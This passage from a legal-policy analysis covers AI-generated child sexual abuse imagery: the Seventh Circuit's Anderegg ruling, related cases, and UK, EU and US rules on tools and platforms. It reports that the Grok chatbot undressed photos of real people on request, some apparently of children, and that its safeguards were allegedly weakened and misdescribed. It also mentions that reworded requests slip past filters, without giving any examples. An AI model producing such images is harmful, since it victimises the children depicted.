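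On 25 August 2026, a unanimous three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). The government had conceded that the charged images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one, which made it hard to dispute the first premise of the argument against punishment. It also said that the possession charge relied solely on what Anderegg kept at home.

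The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had moved in interstate commerce and because *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the earlier decision depended on the films being in a home rather than on what they showed.

The government then offered four reasons for treating synthetic images like real ones: offenders could use them for grooming, they might make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a photograph shows a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. It had left open the possibility that the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse, but the panel found that the government had repeated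 its old arguments. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about the result but said that only the Supreme Court could change its precedents.

The panel's answer on grooming and normalisation is well supported, since the government brought no new evidence on either. Its answer on proof is less convincing. In 2002 the Court said that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech, but it was discussing images that need not be obscene. Obscene images are not protected speech, and the right to possess them rests only on the privacy of the home. A court free to reconsider the question might find that the difficulty of identifying real victims outweighs that privacy.

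Lee also wrote a concurrence (a separate opinion agreeing with the result), which Judge Kolar joined. In it, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance and noted that Justices Thomas and O'Connor had warned in 2002 that technology might make it almost impossible to enforce the laws on real abuse images. Lee also made an argument that the government had not, that demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real CSAM if generators train on it. According to the text at LAW.co, Lee thought the case record was insufficient to settle these questions.

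Anderegg still faces the other three charges, as The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules* reports. The production charge matters most for the ruling's reach because no court in the case has recognised a right to generate obscene images at home, even if the person who makes them may have a right to keep them there.

### Reactions and other courts

Most critics object to the Supreme Court's precedents, which The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, called an "untenable web". PACT, an American charity that campaigns against child trafficking, urges the Court to revisit its 2002 ruling in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), and stresses that generators learn from existing images. Lyons (2026), a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Court Decision Shines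 Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 reasoning deserves reconsideration because the justices could not have imagined AI CSAM at this scale. Calvert (2026), also at the institute, wants the Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography, as he argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Seventh Circuit Update Part 1* (2026) calls the ruling a "big defense win". The best argument for the ruling is probably the one in *Stanley*, that if a government can punish private fantasy because of what it might lead to, its power has few obvious limits.

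There was no public sign of a rehearing or a Supreme Court petition by early December 2026. The ordinary 90-day period for a petition ended on 23 November, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

Other courts have reached different results, partly because the facts differed. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. Receiving an image is a different offence from keeping one, so the decision does not directly conflict with *Anderegg*. In a Florida case, *United States v. Yener*, police had found AI images on a phone that the defendant was carrying at a diner and in a storage unit. In January 2026 the trial judge accepted the reasoning of the lower court in *Anderegg* but refused to dismiss the charge, because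 *Stanley* protects the home and does not extend to a phone elsewhere.

An Ohio case comes closer to a direct conflict. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* announced in February 2026 that a jury had convicted Cody Prater of receiving and possessing both real CSAM and obscene AI images. The judge had ruled before the trial that the Constitution does not protect possession of the AI images. An investigator quoted in the announcement said there was "no distinction under the law" between the two kinds of material, which was wrong even then because prosecutors had charged them as separate kinds of offence.

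The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would bring the penalties closer together by extending sex-offender registration and other consequences of child pornography convictions to convictions under § 1466A. The House had not acted on the bill by August 2026. The bill could not override the constitutional ruling in *Anderegg*.

### State laws

*Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General, reports that at least thirty states had amended their child pornography laws to cover AI-generated content by July 2026. Alabama and Arkansas require an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor. California's law covers AI-generated material showing what "appears to be" a person under 18, and North Carolina's applies if a reasonable person would believe that the image depicts an identifiable individual. A law that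 relies on appearance alone, without requiring obscenity or a real child, is vulnerable under *Free Speech Coalition*, regardless of the outcome of *Anderegg*.

The Seventh Circuit's new ruling could matter in Texas, where possessing obscene material that appears to show a child has been a felony since September 2025, even if the image is a cartoon or made by AI. *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), from the Dallas radio station WBAP, identifies Texas law as a possible constitutional test. The ruling does not bind courts in Texas, but a defendant who kept such an image at home could ask them to follow it.

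### British law

English law can punish an image that shows no real child. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make or distribute an indecent photograph of a child, and since the 1990s the act has also covered "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Possession is an offence under a separate act of 1988. "Indecent" is a much lower threshold than "obscene" in the *Miller* test. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing the images and five for possessing them. Courts count deliberately downloading an image as making it.

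Drawings, cartoons and obvious computer graphics fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes possessing a "prohibited image" of a child punishable by up to three years in prison. To be prohibited, an image must be pornographic, show certain sexual content, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. This threshold is higher than for a pseudo-photograph, but possession at home is also an offence.

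Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, writes that the United Kingdom has no real counterpart to the constitutional framework behind *Anderegg*. British defendants can invoke rights to privacy and free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, but governments may restrict both to prevent crime or protect others, so British courts don't start from anything like the rule in *Stanley*.

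### Three cases compared

Suppose an adult generates a realistic, wholly synthetic image and keeps it on a computer at home. If the image is obscene, federal prosecutors in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin cannot charge him with possessing it there, but they can charge him with producing it. Elsewhere in the United States they can bring both charges, and he can cite *Anderegg* in his defence. If a jury finds that the image is not obscene, he has committed no offence under § 1466A's obscenity provisions. In England, if the image is indecent, he has committed one offence by making it and another by possessing it.

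If he sends the same image to someone, *Stanley* does not protect him anywhere in the United States. Sending an obscene image is a federal crime, and he can face a further charge if the recipient is under 16. He can still cite *Anderegg* against a charge of possessing the image at home, because Anderegg won on that charge even though he also faced charges for distribution and transfer. In England, sending the image also counts as distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph.

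A pupil who turns a classmate's holiday photo into a sexual image has a weaker constitutional defence, because there is a real victim. *Free Speech Coalition* left the federal ban on such images in place, and several appeals courts have since upheld convictions under it. Prosecutors must still show that the image depicts sexually explicit conduct, and nudity alone may not qualify. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers some of the remaining cases by making it a crime to share, or threaten to share, non-consensual intimate images of real people, including AI fakes. In England, making the image is an offence if it is indecent, even if the pupil never shows it to anyone. The age of criminal responsibility there is ten, so secondary school pupils can be prosecuted if prosecutors decide that charging them is in the public interest.

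## Laws on AI tools, services and their makers

A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate uses a tool supplied by a company, and may post the picture on a platform. Punishing the pupil does nothing about the tool, the company or the platform, so governments have begun to regulate these as well as users. In the winter of 2025–26, a single product raised questions about all four.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, and is available on Musk's social platform X. It began offering image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could supply a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to remove the clothes, and its replies often appeared publicly on X. By early January, researchers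 were warning that some of the pictures seemed to show children. The IWF also said that month that it had found criminal images on a dark web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok.

The most quoted estimate is that Grok posted 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to depict children in 11 days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives this as a minimum count of CSAM, but the figure does not support that. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated it from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The estimate implies that the sample contained roughly 100 such images, so chance alone could move the total by about a fifth in either direction. The larger uncertainty is how many of the images were CSAM, because the group's definition of "sexualised" included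 people in underwear or swimwear. Some of those pictures would be CSAM under British or American law and some would not. The estimate could also be too low, because the sample covered only images posted publicly on X.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users. Later in January, X announced changes meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that X's statements about those changes were false or misleading, and that other versions of the product went on producing the images. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police.

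Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to close them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*) and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires X to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of its services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). A Commission official told reporters at the time that X appeared to have skipped the required risk assessment before launching Grok's features in Europe (The Express Tribune, 2026). This was a reason for investigating rather than a finding, and the Commission had still not decided the case in early December. The Paris prosecutor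 is also investigating.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". She argues that the DSA covers Grok either as part of X or as a related system, even if X were to call it a separate product. Her argument looks sound for the version that posted pictures directly to X's public feed, but it is harder to extend to a generator that someone uses on its own.

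The American cases are newer. Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on 23 November 2026, alleging that the companies removed safeguards common in the industry and misled consumers about safety. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports a third suit, which names Musk personally. It alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. Another plaintiff accuses the company of training Grok on CSAM. All of these are allegations, and the three state cases are too recent for any court to have tested them.

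Virginia and Oregon chose consumer-protection law, probably because it lets them base their claims on what the companies told the public. A claim about the pictures would face a defense under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether Section 230 also protects a company when its own model generated the picture.

| Target | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
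|---|---|---|---|
| User | Offences of making, sharing and possessing images | National criminal law; AI Act ban on intentional use | Child pornography and obscenity statutes; Take It Down Act |
| Tool | Offence covering generators made for CSAM; nudification ban | AI Act ban on systems intended for CSAM | State and city action against nudify services |
| Supplier | Liable if it makes or supplies a banned tool | AI Act ban on systems without adequate safeguards | Consumer-protection lawsuits |
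| Platform | Online Safety Act | DSA | Removal duty in the Take It Down Act |

### Britain: the tool as contraband

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program or a data file, so it applies to models fine-tuned for this purpose and to the small add-on files that people trade. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant generated an image.

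A general image generator falls outside the definition even if people misuse it, because nobody made or adapted it to produce child sexual abuse material. The offence applies to people who tune an open-weight model at home for that purpose, or who pass on such a model, but it would do little about a product like Grok.

The same act contains the testing defence that was not yet in operation in November. Ministers will be able to authorise AI developers, child-protection bodies and others to use it.

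In May 2026 Ofcom referred to new legislation that bans nudification tools and requires platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. Making an indecent image of a child was already a crime regardless of the tool used, so for images of children the ban mainly adds liability for the tool's suppliers. Before the ban, Ofcom had to act against nudification services indirectly. In November 2025 it fined the company behind one of them £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, rather than for the images the service made.

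Ofcom writes codes of practice for platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published on 16 November, announces that sites and apps "must introduce more robust measures". However, the codes contain recommendations, and a company can meet its legal duty in other ways. Most companies will still treat the codes as rules, because following them counts as complying.

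Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament that relevant services should use technology that detects previously unidentified abuse images. Of the changes, this matters most for AI CSAM because hash matching misses images that no hotline has catalogued. Murray said platforms should also ban users who generate, share or upload CSAM. The changes extend hash matching to pornography services. Parliament has 40 days to object, after which Ofcom issues the measures and they take effect 21 days later. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, puts that date at February 2027.

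The new rules will mostly miss a fake nude that circulates in a class group chat, because the duty to look for unknown images applies only to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly. In encrypted chats, a platform can judge a group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that British police have reported. Ofcom says it has no power under the act to regulate devices, so it cannot make companies scan messages on a phone before the user sends them. It can order a company to use accredited software to search private messages, but the accreditation standards only came into force in September, and Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool.

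### The EU ban

The EU went further than Britain on general-purpose products. An amendment to its AI Act, in force since July 2026, added a prohibition in Article 5(1)(bb) that began to apply on 2 December. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international association of abuse hotlines, sets out what it forbids:

1. supplying a system specifically intended to generate or manipulate CSAM;
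2. supplying a system for which CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, if adequate safeguards are absent;
3. intentionally using an AI system to generate or manipulate CSAM.

The AI Act's ban uses the definition of child sexual abuse material in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist. A "without right" defence in national law can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban does not apply to what Grok did in January, but it applies to any version of Grok on the EU market now.

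Regulators deciding what is foreseeable have to consider how a system is built as well as how it is advertised. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the relevant factors as design, training, architecture, capabilities and the functions open to users.

A nudify service is the easiest case. It is illegal under the first limb if its operator markets it for undressing children. Saying that the service is for pictures of adults, as most operators would, helps them very little, because a neighbouring provision, Article 5(1)(ba), bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A service that undresses whoever is in the photograph will also foreseeably undress children, so it needs safeguards that reliably prevent this. A disclaimer asking users to upload only pictures of adults would surely not be enough. Borderline pictures remain in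 doubt, since the directive's definition requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes.

It is harder to tell whether the act covers a hosted general image generator. Nobody intends such a generator to make CSAM, so the answer depends on the second limb. Misuse is foreseeable for almost any capable generator by now. Whether the result is "reproducible" is less clear, because these models give different results each time. If a request gets past the safeguards once in ten thousand attempts, a determined user can reproduce the result, but most people would call the safeguards good, and the act does not specify a rate. It is also unclear whether a cleverly worded request that gets round a filter counts against the provider, though the fact that it involves no technical modification suggests that it does. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes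 effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards but does not specify how well they must work.

Open-weight models are the least certain case. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not extend to systems that Article 5 prohibits. But Article 5 covers AI *systems*, and the act treats a bare model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. A developer who publishes only parameters may therefore fall outside the ban, while one who publishes a ready-to-run program probably doesn't. It is also unclear what counts as a "significant technical modification". Fine-tuning a model on new pictures seems significant, but a regulator could reasonably decide that loading a small file made by a stranger is not, because it takes little skill. The ban is much more likely to apply to someone who adapts a model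 for CSAM and offers it to others, since producing CSAM is that version's intended purpose.

The ban on use may also not reach someone generating images at home, because the AI Act generally exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional ends. Those cases fall to criminal law, which the EU is revising separately. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on a new version of the 2011 directive that covers AI CSAM, deepfakes and systems designed or adapted to produce the material. In early December, the deal still needed formal adoption, according to INHOPE. Each country must then write the rules into its own law.

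### The United States: removal first

American federal law concentrates on users and platforms. The Take It Down Act creates criminal offences and, since 19 May 2026, has required services that mainly host content from users to run a process through which victims can ask for removal. A valid request must identify the image, include a signed statement that the person depicted did not consent, and give contact details. After receiving one, the platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

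The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. States cannot, which partly explains why Virginia and Oregon sued under their own consumer laws. The act also does nothing about a picture until someone has posted it and the victim, or someone acting for the victim, has found it. Civil-liberties groups object that the 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking, particularly as the act protects platforms that remove material in good faith. This is a real drawback, but 48 hours is already a long time for a child whose fake nude is going round a school.

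States and cities have targeted nudify services. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under California's unfair-competition law. By summer 2025 about ten of the sites were offline or unreachable from California. California then passed a law in 2025 that lets public prosecutors pursue companies that knowingly help these services stay in business. Operators can use shell companies and new web addresses to hide, but they still need hosting and a way to take payment.

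### Other approaches

Since December 2024, an enforceable industry standard in Australia has applied to high-risk image generators and also to sites that distribute models, which most other countries do not regulate. In 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner warned a British company whose nudify services were drawing about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The company blocked access from Australia but remained free to serve users elsewhere.

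Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026. The Express Tribune reported that Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after xAI said it had added safety measures. xAI responded to the blocks within weeks, when Europe's investigation had barely begun, but many governments were pressing the company at once, so it is impossible to say how much any one block contributed. Blocking also denies a whole population the lawful uses of a product, and it can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

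South Korea places more legal responsibility on users by banning people from possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes. Rules on suppliers would not cover these users.

### Vague standards, open models and borders

Lawyers have complained that both the British and the European rules are vague. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Smith (2025) questions whether criteria that leave platforms to evaluate and configure their own detection tools are clear enough under human-rights law, which requires certainty when a rule restricts expression. The draft proposals he was writing about also covered fraud, but Ofcom has since dropped automatic fraud detection and said it had a "high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images. This answers part of Smith's objection, because whether a picture is CSAM usually depends less on context than whether a message is a scam.

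The phrase "adequate safeguards" in the AI Act is vaguer. The usual justification is that a fixed list would be out of date within a year and would tell offenders what to get around. The Commission is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), but such guidelines do not bind courts, and the ban already applies. A more basic difficulty is that a company can't show its safeguards are adequate if it may not lawfully test them against actual child sexual abuse material. Countries that want to enforce the second limb fairly will need a workable legal defence for testing, which the AI Act so far leaves to national law.

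Open-source developers worry instead that a strict reading would make them responsible for what strangers do with a model they can't supervise after release. They do choose the training data and decide what to publish, but Creţu and colleagues found that filtering children out of the data gives no protection once someone can fine-tune the model, so better data alone would not make an open release safe. The second limb comes close to banning capable open-weight image generators in Europe if regulators treat easy fine-tuning as insignificant modification, but hardly affects them if all fine-tuning counts as significant. The British approach of punishing whoever adapts the model, combined with Australian-style duties on the sites that distribute it, avoids that choice but does nothing about the original release.

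The most practical objection is that these laws are hard to enforce across borders. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market, but EU regulators can't easily collect a fine from an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe. Large companies are easier to reach, but they are also better able to resist enforcement. American officials have pressed the EU to scale back enforcement of the DSA, and *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes a perception in US politics that British and European safety laws overreach.

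One answer is to put pressure on the companies through which nudify services reach customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission has begun asking Google, Apple and Meta what part they play in distributing the apps. All three have large businesses in Europe and can remove an app or an advert without finding out who is behind it.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not finished enforcing the old rules. Her doubt is reasonable in the case of X, where the DSA already applied and ten months of investigation had produced no decision. But the DSA regulates platforms and other intermediaries, so it largely excludes a nudify service that runs from its own website and hosts nothing for the public. The AI Act ban fills that gap, provided that national authorities can find the operators and fine them.
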